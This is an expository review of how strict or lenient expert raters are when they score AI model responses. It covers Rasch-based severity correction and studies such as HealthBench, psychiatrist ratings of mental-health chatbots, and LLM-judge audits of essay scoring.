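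Shuffling does not help if all the work in a domain is weak. Chong and colleagues explain that examiners judge each performance against a standard they have formed from earlier ones. A lawyer who sees only poor legal responses may come to see them as normal and score them generously, which would hide part of a real gap between medicine and law. Benchmark responses of known quality would give the lawyer another point of reference.

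An expert's severity can drift over months or years, which matters when a developer asks the same expert to score successive models. Hung and Wang (2012), in *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points*, followed five managers who rated 238 workers on four occasions. One manager was always the strictest, but the managers' severity followed no predictable pattern. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national writing examination from 2002 to 2014 and also found that individual judges' characteristics were unstable from one administration to the next. A developer therefore can't assume that an expert is as severe as they were last year. Mixing some of the old model's responses into the new batch would show whether the expert's severity has changed.

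### Whether specific criteria reduce severity

Judges probably differ less when they answer specific yes-or-no questions than when they give an overall rating from 1 to 5, and some evidence supports this. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes a 2011 study by Barkaoui in which novice and experienced judges were closer in severity when they scored several aspects of an essay separately than when they gave one overall score. Chong and colleagues report that physicians and trained non-physicians agree well on checklists but poorly on whether a student should pass. The non-physicians misclassified up to 25% of students, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to give credit for certain lines of questioning.

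Homer and Ababei (2026), in *Evidencing improvement in examiner calibration in OSCEs*, looked for features of the marking materials that help examiners agree. They used 8,238 sittings of PLAB 2 stations in which two examiners had each assessed a different group of candidates. For each examiner, they plotted a line relating detailed scores to overall grades, and treated a small area between the two lines as a sign of good calibration. They compared the ten best-calibrated and ten worst-calibrated of 382 stations. The best tended to be newer and have more detailed guidance. Such guidance might, for example, expand "Takes history" to say that the candidate should ask when the pain began and where it is.

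This is weaker evidence than an experiment. The person who rated the materials knew which stations had done well, and differences between stations explained only 1.5% of the variation in alignment. The measure could also miss severity altogether, because an examiner who gave low detailed scores and equally low overall grades might have the same line as a lenient colleague.

Checklists do not eliminate differences in severity. Finn, Cantillon and Flaherty (2014), in *Exploration of a possible relationship between examiner stringency and personality factors*, had 12 examiners score recordings of the same six students. The examiners used a checklist and an overall rating but received no training. Even for hand-washing, their median marks ranged from 16.1 to 38.1 out of 40. Without the strictest examiner, the lowest median was still 22.4. In PLAB 2, judges accounted for a larger share of the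 variance in detailed scores than in overall grades.

The Rasch model shows why yes-or-no criteria may not reduce the effect of severity. Suppose a rubric has ten equally difficult criteria and an average judge would credit a response with seven of them. A judge who is one logit stricter on every criterion would credit it with about 4.6, a drop of 24% of the scale. In the earlier worked example, a one-logit difference lowered the score by 0.76 points on the scale from 1 to 5, or 19%. Wording that leaves less room for personal standards should help. Physicians will probably differ less over whether a chatbot "tells the user to call emergency services" than over whether it "responds appropriately to an emergency", even if they answer both with yes or no.

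### Whether experience or personality predicts severity

Examination records show that a judge's background is a poor predictor of their severity, and the results of smaller studies are no clearer. Chong and colleagues list inexperience among the factors that raise clinical marks, but the inexperienced essay judges in Cushing Weigle's study were stricter than their colleagues.

Finn and colleagues gave their 12 examiners a questionnaire on five personality traits and found no significant relationship with severity. After they dropped one outlier, the correlation was 0.73 for neuroticism and −0.66 for openness to experience. With 11 people and five traits, these correlations may well be due to chance. Their direction is also unclear, because the researchers take the first to mean that more neurotic examiners are stricter but say they calculated it from the examiners' scores, where a higher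 value would mean leniency. An evaluator will learn more about an expert's strictness by having the expert score a few benchmark responses.

### Calibration and pressure to conform

Agreement after a calibration session can mean that judges now understand the standard in the same way, or that they have given in to a senior colleague or to the panel. Chong and colleagues report that when several examiners are present, those with more expertise or apparent authority influence the others' scores. If judges settle each score together, their agreement is weak evidence of how they would have scored alone. Independent scores on new responses are a better test of calibration.

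A deeper objection to training judges until they agree is that experts may legitimately differ about the same performance. Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, distinguish this view from the view that disagreement is error. Thampy and colleagues likewise point out that judges who become stricter after calibration may have moved closer to the right standard or suppressed sound professional judgment. Some of the 16 examiners whom Edwards and colleagues interviewed rejected the panel's score, particularly when they found its reasons unconvincing.

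Suppose psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot should urge every user who mentions suicide to call a crisis line or first ask about the user's intentions. A panel might decide that a response without an immediate referral gets at most a 2. Judges trained on that rule would agree closely, but psychiatrists would be as divided as before. A developer who saw only the judges' scores would underestimate how many psychiatrists approve of asking first.

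A shared rule is still reasonable if the developer has chosen a policy and wants to know whether a model follows it. If the aim is to learn what competent professionals think of the model, their disagreement is part of the result. Evaluators can serve both purposes by keeping the scores and reasons that judges gave independently before the discussion and reporting them alongside the calibrated ones.

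## How far experts differ when they score the same AI responses

Even trained examiners who share a syllabus and a pass mark differ in severity. Experts who score AI models often have neither, so they could well differ more. A few recent studies had several experts score the same AI responses, and their results appear to conflict. Three psychiatrists hardly agreed, while three experts in chemical and biological safety agreed closely. Differences among 186 physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts.

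### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. Some users described their symptoms openly and others only hinted at them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. After attending the 90-minute calibration session mentioned earlier, three psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

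| Factor | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Magnitude of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
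| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |
| All eight | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 0.269 |

Every factor had an ICC below 0.40, which Jafari and colleagues count as poor. Even the average of all three judges' scores had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor. Much of the disagreement was consistent in direction. Judge A scored higher than Judge C in 52% of their comparisons and lower in 15%. Their average scores differed most on boundaries, by 1.69 points. This factor covers how clearly a response explains a chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help.

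Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers take to mean that when one judge scored high, the others systematically scored low. A large gap in severity can also make alpha negative, even when judges rank the responses in the same order. In the invented example in the first section, two judges ranked five responses identically but had a negative kappa because one always scored a point lower.

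The three judges disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where their scores differed from the three-judge mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues stress that experts differ most where mistakes are most dangerous. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but modest (0.14 points, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

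### Which way the harm scales run

In the paper's results section, a higher harm score means more potential harm. The section concludes that Judge C saw the responses as more dangerous and less helpful than the other judges did. In the appendix's rubric, however, a higher score means less harm. A response likely to cause death or irreversible harm gets a 1, and one with no foreseeable harm gets a 5.

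The appendix is almost certainly right that 5 is the best score. The methods section defines every factor that way too, and the judges had the rubric on screen while they worked. The averages would make little sense if 5 were the worst score, because all three psychiatrists would then have considered the typical response close to life-threatening.

Judge C was therefore the strictest judge on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm, and the two tendencies partly cancel in the overall means. Without the two harm factors, the means are 4.14 for Judge A, 3.70 for Judge B and 3.27 for Judge C. The gap between A and C is then 0.88 points instead of 0.55. (If the results section were right, an analyst would have to reverse the harm scores before averaging, and the gap across all eight factors would be 0.76.)

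A single correction for Judge C would make some scores worse. Adding 0.55 points to all of C's scores would make C's overall mean equal to Judge A's, but it would also raise C's average on the harm factors from 4.76 to 5.3, above the top of the scale. Any adjustment would need a separate severity for each factor, or at least for each group of similar factors.

### Why a constant cannot repair a column of 2s

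Even a separate correction for boundaries would achieve little, because Judge C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). Judge A gave 170 responses a 4, and Judge C gave 163 of those a 2.

Adding 1.69 points to Judge C's scores would make the two averages equal, but it would also turn all 332 scores of 2 into 3.69, while Judge A spread the same responses over 3, 4 and 5. Any differences Judge C may have seen among those responses are missing from the scores, and adding a constant can't recover them. Severity normally lowers a judge's scores without changing their order, but here it led Judge C to give almost every response the same score.

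A many-facet Rasch model with separate thresholds for each judge would describe the pattern better. It would estimate a very high threshold between 2 and 3 for Judge C, so a 2 from Judge C could mean anything from a poor response to a fairly good one. The model would then use the other judges' scores to tell those responses apart. If Judge C had been the only judge, the estimates would have been very uncertain.

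Comparing two models' scores from the same judge would not solve the problem either. It cancels the judge's severity, but Judge C gave a 2 to all but 28 responses, an average of seven per model, and only those 28 could produce any difference between the models. The scores would mostly show which model occasionally did what Judge C wanted.

The judges also disagreed more about some models than others. On boundaries, the three judges' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.92 points for GPT-5 and 0.65 points for Llama 3.2. The choice of judge may therefore have changed how far apart the models appeared.

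### 186 physicians and yes-or-no verdicts

A much larger data set comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models answer health questions. Physicians decided whether a response met a criterion, such as referring an emergency to urgent care or asking for missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one response checked against one criterion. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians. In 77% of the verdicts, the physician decided that the response met the criterion.

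| Source | Variance | Share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% | 6.6 points |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% | 16.9 points |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% | 38.4 points |

The last column is the square root of the variance, in percentage points. If an average physician passes 76% of responses, one who is a standard deviation stricter passes about 69%. The difference between the pass rates of two randomly chosen physicians has a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Few developers would ignore a nine-point difference between two models, so severity matters even though it accounts for only 2.4% of the variance.

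Physician severity accounts for only a small share of the variance in a single yes-or-no verdict because each verdict is very noisy. If one physician judges 100 responses on the same criteria, the residual variance of the pass rate falls to about 0.0015, while the physician variance stays at 0.0043. Severity then makes up about three-quarters of the variance from these two sources.

The estimate of 6.6 points does not isolate severity, because the analysis adjusts for the criterion but not for the individual response. A physician who happened to receive weaker responses would look stricter. When Borgohain and Mariathas also adjusted for the conversation's theme, the physician's share of the variance fell to 1.8%, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 5.6 points.

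General severity also doesn't capture how a physician can be strict on some criteria and lenient on others. Adding a term for each combination of physician and criterion halved the variance attributed to criteria. If the new term accounts for the half that was removed, its standard deviation would be about 12 points, nearly twice that of general severity. Judge C's scores on boundaries and harm show a more extreme version of this pattern.

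The researchers equate the residual with pattern and occasion noise, but it must also contain real differences in quality between responses, because their model has no term for the response. The rate of disagreement gives a rough way to separate the two. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no verdicts half of that rate, 0.11, is the variance within a case. Severity accounts for only about 0.004 of this variance, and the other 0.106 is pattern and occasion noise. That leaves roughly 0.04 of the residual for real differences between responses.

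Fuller scenarios might reduce some of this disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labeled some prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Judges disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt left out information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The rate was 13.4% where the medical question itself had no settled answer. However, the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether judges disagreed.

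### Chemical and biological safety experts

In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored two sets of 50 items on scales from 0 to 100. They scored one set for how well models kept to their safety rules under pressure, and the other for how usable any harmful content was. Agreement between the experts, measured by ICC(2,1), was 0.912 for the first set and 0.853 for the second.

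These figures are excellent, but one expert gave much lower scores than the other two. The experts' averages were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2 on the first scale, safety under pressure, and 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3 on the second. If a developer had required an average of 60 for safety under pressure, the models would have passed on two experts' scores and failed on the third's.

The ICC can be so high because the items varied even more than the experts did. Given the experts' averages, an ICC of 0.912 implies that the quality of the first 50 items had a standard deviation of at least 21 points.

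Jin and colleagues call the low-scoring expert stricter on both scales, but a low score is bad for the model on safety and good for it on harmful content. This expert seems to have given low numbers generally, or to have wanted more evidence before giving a high one. As with the psychiatrists, an analyst has to check which end of each scale favors the model before calling an expert severe.

An LLM judge scored the same items higher than the experts did, by an average of 23.8 points for safety and 18.4 for harm. It ranked the items in a broadly similar order, with correlations of 0.78 for safety and 0.63 for harm. The safety gap was 17 points on items the judge rated safe and 40 on those it rated unsafe, so subtracting a constant from its scores would not have corrected them either. Jin and colleagues therefore use its scores only to rank models.

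### Ten physicians on short medical answers

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge five models' answers to 200 examination-style questions. Each answer filled one gap in a sentence, and the physicians either marked it correct or incorrect, or abstained. They worked from written guidelines and a reference answer but had no calibration session. On average, two physicians agreed on 84% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.61.

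The same physicians also rated the same questions as easy, medium or hard, going by their own impression. Their agreement was far lower, with an alpha of 0.21, although alpha and kappa are different statistics. Experts who agree on whether an answer is right may still disagree when they have to set their own standard.

The physicians' option to abstain may also have helped. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while the psychiatrists had to score every response.

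### Why the studies seem to clash

The results conflict partly because the statistics measure different things. The psychiatrists' 0.087 is the share of variance that reflects differences between responses, so a low value means poor agreement. The 2.4% in HealthBench is the share that reflects differences between physicians, so a low value means that severity plays a small part. Borgohain and Mariathas call both kinds of figure an ICC, and set their 2.4% beside a value of 0.43 from another study that measured agreement between clinicians.

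Physicians in HealthBench agreed on 78% of verdicts, but two of them would agree 65% of the time by chance because 77% of verdicts were positive. Their chance-corrected agreement was not especially high, with a kappa of about 0.38. Most of their disagreement was about particular cases rather than how strict they were in general.

Expressing severity as a percentage of the scale makes the studies easier to compare.

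| Study | Judges | Agreement | Standard deviation of severity (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues, all factors | 3 | ICC 0.27 | 7 |
| Jafari and colleagues, boundaries | 3 | ICC 0.09 | 23 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 | kappa about 0.38 | 7 |
| Jin and colleagues, safety | 3 | ICC 0.91 | 7 |
| Jin and colleagues, harm | 3 | ICC 0.85 | 5 |

Except for boundaries, the values in the last column vary little, although the agreement figures range from poor to excellent. The values are also close to the 7% and 8% from the clinical examinations PACES and PLAB 2. Agreement figures are therefore a poor guide to how many points a strict judge takes off. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, avoids this problem by reporting severity in both logits and raw points.

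The uniformity may be partly luck. With three judges, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. One unusual expert has a large effect on a panel of three but almost none on a panel of 186. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven outlying physicians, the overall rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Their estimate of σ_J is the best available for medical evaluations with yes-or-no verdicts, while the small studies mainly show how far individual experts can depart from it.

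The rating format probably matters too, as it does in examinations. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers checked models' reasoning one legal issue at a time and reached an alpha of 0.87. But experts can still differ on yes-or-no questions. In Afrasyab's *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged whether 50 AI answers dealt appropriately with missing information. One said yes to 52% and the other to 70%. The gap is imprecise because it rests on nine answers, but it is about twice the typical difference between two HealthBench physicians. Each clinician had to decide how much caution was appropriate.

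Subject matter has a similar effect. A medical term that fills a gap in a sentence is usually right or wrong. But one of Jafari and colleagues' judges remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response," and psychiatrists who read a single exchange cannot know who the user is or what happened next.

### Whether severity is an error or a standard

Jafari and colleagues object to treating Judge C's low scores as an error. In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Judge A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was content if it avoided harm, even if it did little else. Judge B worried that a safe but cold response would make a user leave without seeking help. Judge C gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated a user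 is or whom they might consult.

All three positions are defensible, and averaging them can produce a score that none of the judges would accept. Suppose Judge A gives a response a 4 for boundaries because they seem clear, and Judge C gives it a 2 because they see no disclaimer. The average is 3, which the rubric defines as a response with a partial disclaimer that is still somewhat too directive. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that averages and majority votes favor majority opinion and suppress minority views.

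Jafari and colleagues also doubt that more calibration would have helped, since it could have merely made the experts conform. They recommend that experts state their approach before scoring and that developers report the scores separately for each approach.

Two problems weaken the evidence that each judge followed a coherent philosophy. First, the paper bases its account of Judge C partly on the harm scores, which it interprets in the wrong direction. A psychiatrist can consistently believe that a response is harmless but lacks a proper disclaimer, but that is not the general pessimism the paper describes. Second, each judge scored every response only once, so the data cannot show whether they would have applied the same standards a month later.

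Experts' later explanations may not describe how they actually scored. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals and later explained their criteria in a questionnaire. They tried to make a language model imitate each expert by editing some of its parameters. Adding the expert's stated criteria to basic background information made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. The editing method may have caused this, but Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they cannot easily put into words, and that some explanations may be rationalizations made afterward. They still regard much of the disagreement among experts as real professional diversity.

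The psychiatrists' rubric may also have caused some of the conflict. It assigns a 2 to responses with "no disclaimer" that overstep into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 to responses that clearly state the chatbot's role. A response that has no disclaimer but stays within the chatbot's role fits neither description. Judge C seems to have scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, and Judge A on the appropriate behavior.

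The VERA-MH rubric specifies in advance that a chatbot that fails to remind users it is an AI gets the middle rating, "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. Bentley and colleagues gave their six clinicians a form with 30 specific items, and the clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77 on much the same subject the psychiatrists had disagreed about. Still, in more than a quarter of the disagreements, one clinician chose the best rating and another the worst. The most serious fault determined the rating, so a disagreement over one item could move a response from one end of the scale to the other.

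Defenders of the psychiatrists can reply that such a rubric only moves the decision from the judges to the people who write the rubric. The VERA-MH clinicians also received feedback after every 30 conversations and all worked for the company whose staff ran the study, so psychiatrists elsewhere might not choose the same rule.

The main argument for removing severity is fairness. A model should not get a boundaries score of 2.1 from one psychiatrist when it would have got 3.8 from another, just as a candidate should not fail because of a strict examiner. This argument works best when an examination board has set a standard that its examiners have agreed to apply. AI evaluations often have no such standard, so the adjustment uses the panel's average instead, which depends on who was chosen for the panel. The three psychiatrists averaged 3.16 on boundaries, but without Judge C the average would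 have been 3.68.

Leaving scores unadjusted also favors a particular standard. If a developer hires one psychiatrist and publishes the raw scores, the evaluation rests on that psychiatrist's standard, and readers can't tell how unusual it is. This is a reason to measure raters' severity, even for people who consider it legitimate.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked a Thai bar examination answer that reached the right result but left out a decisive legal citation. They agreed that the result was correct, yet they gave the answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. The marking rules allowed 0 or 1 if the reasoning was unusable and 7 or 8 if it was good, but did not cover missing citations. Subtracting a constant from the second and third examiners' scores would hide this gap in the rules, which the examination board needs to resolve.

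Judge C's requirement is similar, because someone else could apply it. A developer could have another person check which responses contain an explicit reminder and see whether those are the ones Judge C scored above 2. By contrast, the low-scoring expert in *FUSE* scored in steps of five and never used the top of the harm scale, which may just be a habit with numbers. Unless the expert can give a reason for it, adjusting those scores loses no useful information.

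For boundaries, the developer could report how many responses contain the reminder and have the psychiatrists score only the rest of the factor. Readers who share Judge C's view could use that count, and the remaining differences between the judges would be easier to treat as differences in severity.

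## Whether correcting for severity changes conclusions about AI systems

If an evaluator treats the differences between judges as severity, correcting for them may change which AI system looks best, depending largely on which judges scored which systems. Researchers have only begun to compare raw and adjusted results. In one re-analysis, two systems rose to the top of the ranking after adjustment. In another study, the judges were almost equally strict, so there was little to adjust.

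### Balanced and unbalanced assignment

Suppose a lenient judge's scores average 4.0 for Model A and 3.8 for Model B, and a strict judge scores both models exactly one point lower. The evaluator can divide the responses between the two judges in several ways.

| Assignment | Strict judge's share of A | Strict judge's share of B | Average of A | Average of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
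| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 3.5 | 3.3 | +0.2 |
| Uneven | 80% | 20% | 3.2 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| One judge per model | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 3.8 | −0.8 |

The strict judge lowers each model's average in proportion to the share of its responses that the judge scored. If d is the gap in severity, and p_A and p_B are the two shares, then

error in (A minus B) = −d (p_A − p_B)

In the second row the error is −0.6, which turns Model A's lead of 0.2 into a deficit of 0.4. Constant severity therefore cancels when each judge scores the same share of every system's responses (for example, all of them). It distorts the comparison when strict judges score a larger share of one system's responses than of another's. If strict judges score half a point lower than lenient ones, a 20-percentage-point difference in the share they score shifts the comparison by 0.1 points, which can matter when the systems are close.

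An analyst can correct the second row because each judge scored both models, and Model A is ahead by 0.2 in each judge's scores. The analyst cannot correct the third row without outside information, for the same reason that the physician's and the lawyer's scores could not be corrected.

*Too Late to Prune* used a balanced design, and correcting for the four raters' estimated biases, which ranged from −1.37 to 0.94 points, did not change the teams' scores. Some researchers who compare machine translation systems also use balanced designs to protect against rater bias. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), the same three annotators evaluated every system's translation of a given document. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) proposes judging such designs by how often repeating the evaluation would produce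 the same ranking, since training and precise guidelines cannot guarantee that raters will agree.

If each judge scores every system equally often, differences in overall severity between judges don't bias comparisons between the systems. They still raise or lower the scores themselves, so whether a model reaches a release threshold depends on who the judges are. This balanced design also doesn't correct for a judge who is strict with only one of the systems.

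### OpenAI's summarization ratings

The largest reported change in a ranking comes from data that OpenAI released after training models to summarize text. Fifteen trained judges had rated summaries of 639 news articles on 7-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems, including language models trained in different ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish compared how the systems ranked in three analyses of the 6,312 ratings.

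T5, with 11 billion parameters, ranked first among the language models in the raw averages. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on reference summaries of news articles came second. A model of the same size came third, and it was trained with human feedback, meaning that its developers rewarded it for producing summaries that people preferred.

The second analysis used a Rasch model with no term for judges, so it did not adjust for severity. The human-feedback model moved into second place, just behind T5. That change must have come from another step, such as converting scores to logits or rounding the average when a summary had several judges.

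The third analysis added each judge's severity and thresholds. Two human-feedback models, the one just mentioned and a smaller one with 1.3 billion parameters, now ranked above every other system, including the human writers. T5 and the model trained on reference summaries came next. Several models with no training in summarization stayed near the bottom in every analysis.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the new ranking to differences between the judges. Three judges were mostly lenient and three mostly severe. One of the severe judges, Judge 10, also kept to the middle of the scale and had helped score the larger human-feedback model. They conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient judges scored them, and that others had looked weak because severe judges scored them.

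A large change in the ranking is surprising, and open to doubt, because the assignment of summaries to judges was mostly balanced. Most judges scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a judge who was harsh with every system would have lowered all 19 systems' scores about equally. Severity could still have affected the ranking through the incomplete sets, or if judges were harsher with some systems than with others.

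Another problem is that the researchers fitted the model separately for each system, after failing to estimate a version that included all of them. Each of the 19 fits therefore has its own zero point, as the medical and legal domains did in the earlier example, and the paper describes no step to align them.

Setting the average severity to zero in each fit corrects for differences among the judges who scored T5, but not for a difference between T5's judges as a group and another system's judges. If one system happened to get stricter judges, its estimated quality would still be too low, which is the error the adjustment was supposed to remove. The comparison between systems is sound only if their groups of judges were equally strict on average.

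Fitting each system separately also discards much of the information that connects the judges. When one judge scores 19 summaries of the same article, those scores link the systems, but a model fitted to a single system can't use those links. It can connect judges only through summaries that at least two of them scored. There were 371 of these, or about 20 per system. If all 15 judges scored a system, connecting them would take at least 14 links between pairs of judges, so some of the 19 data sets may have been barely connected or disconnected.

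The data were also thin for each pairing of judge and system. On average, a judge rated about 22 summaries from each system, and the analysis estimated six thresholds for every pairing, although most judges seldom used the lower scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that many of their estimates of centrality came from small samples.

They call the work a proof of concept, not a definitive measurement, and want to see it repeated with more ratings and more than four criteria. That description is right, because the study shows that the choice of scoring model can change which system ranks first but does not establish that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries. A simple check would be to compare the systems' raw averages on only the articles for which a single judge scored all 19 summaries. If T5 still led, severity that each judge applied equally to all systems could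 not explain why the top system changed.

Fitting separate models is less of a problem when the comparison does not depend on their zero points. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 LLM judges, then correlated the two sets of quality estimates. Adding a constant to every estimate in one set would not change that correlation.

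The correlation was only 0.37, even though both models had removed differences in severity. It rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest LLM judges, so the choice of judges still made a big difference after the adjustment. People and LLM judges also tended to have larger errors on different cases, a disagreement that correcting for severity cannot remove. After the adjustment, the sizes of the remaining errors in their scores correlated at only 0.15.

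### Safety ratings and programming tutors

DICES is a public data set of safety ratings for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. Its raters are members of the public, not domain experts, and were chosen to balance gender and ethnicity. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratings that five of them gave to 100 conversations. All five had answered no, unsure or yes to six questions about each conversation, such as whether it contained bias or misinformation.

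The usual agreement statistics were poor. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.24 across the six questions, and pairs of raters gave the same answer between 28% and 63% of the time. These figures do not show why the raters disagreed. The Rasch analysis found that each rater applied a fairly steady standard, with infit values from 0.89 to 1.16 (the ideal is 1), but that the standards were far apart, with severities spanning 2.49 logits. When the rater most inclined to report harm was equally likely to choose either of two neighboring answers, the rater least inclined to do so favored the less harmful one by about 12 to 1.

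A higher score meant more harm, as on the harm scale in *FUSE*. The rater Niu and colleagues call the most severe flagged the least harm, and so was the most lenient toward the chatbot.

The analysis also revealed a fault in the answer scale. As the evidence of harm increased, the most likely answer changed directly from "no" to "yes", and was never "unsure". Averaging answers scored 0, 1 and 2 treats "unsure" as halfway between "no" and "yes", which the raters' behavior does not support. Niu and colleagues suggest dropping the option or defining it more clearly.

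The study did not compare raw and adjusted scores for the conversations, but adjustment could not have changed their order. When the same judges score everything on the same criteria, as they did here, the basic Rasch model gives the same ranking as the raw totals. Adjustment matters more for levels, such as the share of conversations that count as harmful. It also would not have made the raters agree, because a constant difference in severity does not lower a correlation, and average correlations between pairs of raters were only 0.23 to 0.37. These correlations may be low partly because some raters flagged so little that their scores hardly varied, but much of the weakness probably reflects disagreement about which conversations were harmful.

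Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, analyzed 36,400 ratings from the DICES data set and found that Asian raters detected harm 39.1% of the time and White raters 28.7% of the time. A developer who recruited raters from only one of these groups could make the same chatbot look noticeably safer or less safe. Niu and colleagues think that differences among DICES raters may reflect legitimate views of harm, which the data set was built to capture.

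The opposite pattern appeared in a study of experts. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2026), two subject experts judged 249 exchanges between students and CodeHelp, an AI tutor used in a university programming course. The experts trained together on 20 exchanges, then decided independently whether each response met five criteria, such as identifying the student's mistake and giving accurate guidance.

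In the study by Shin and colleagues, the two experts' estimated severities were −0.036 and +0.036 logits. That gap changes a 50% chance of a yes by less than two percentage points, so correcting for severity would have changed almost nothing. Cohen's kappa was low to moderate even though the two experts were almost equally strict. Shin and colleagues suggest that lopsided answers, such as those on the accuracy of the guidance, explain the low kappa.

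Giving each expert a single severity estimate can hide differences between criteria. The first expert said yes more often when judging whether the tutor located the mistake (54.2% against 48.2%) and less often when judging whether its suggested next steps were correct (82.7% against 86.7%). These gaps partly cancel in the overall estimate. Shin and colleagues note that their model could be extended to let severity vary by criterion.

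The main conclusion about the tutor is that, after adjustment for rater severity, identifying and locating mistakes were the hardest criteria for it to satisfy. In an average exchange where the student had supplied too little information, its estimated chance was about 19% for identifying the mistake, about 18% for locating it, and 50% for providing relevant guidance. But in their raw answers, the experts credited the tutor with identifying the mistake more often (about 52% of exchanges) than with providing relevant guidance (about 40%).

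Severity cannot explain this reversal, because the two experts were almost equally strict. Both judged every exchange on every criterion, so the basic Rasch model would have kept the criteria in their raw order. The extra term for whether students had given enough information adds only about four percentage points to each of these chances. The finding that diagnosis is the tutor's main weakness is hard to rely on until someone explains the reversal.

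### A preregistered test with LLM judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* is the most careful test of whether severity changes a ranking, and its raters are language models. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. The researcher fixed the hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting the data.

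The models differed widely in severity. On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model's scores averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe model's averaged 189 points below, a range of 219 points. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores on the Portuguese essays, between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who chose a judge by its correlation would not have noticed the 219-point range.

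The next step was to test whether correcting for severity would change which LLM judge agreed best with people. This test ranked the judges, not the essays or the AI systems that a judge might evaluate. The measure of agreement was quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. Unlike a correlation, this kappa falls when a judge is consistently too harsh, so correcting for severity could plausibly have changed the order.

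The researcher estimated each judge's severity on a random half of the essays, subtracted it from that judge's scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed order, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale. The researcher then repeated the procedure with the corrections shuffled among the judges to see how large a reversal chance could produce. None of the 16 reversals exceeded 0.107, the threshold for statistical significance.

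The test could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11, which is more than half the distance between the worst judge's kappa on the full set (0.18) and the best judge's (0.38). The top five judges in the test were within 0.031 of one another, so severity could have determined their order without the test detecting it. According to the audit, the result limits the size of such effects but does not rule out small ones.

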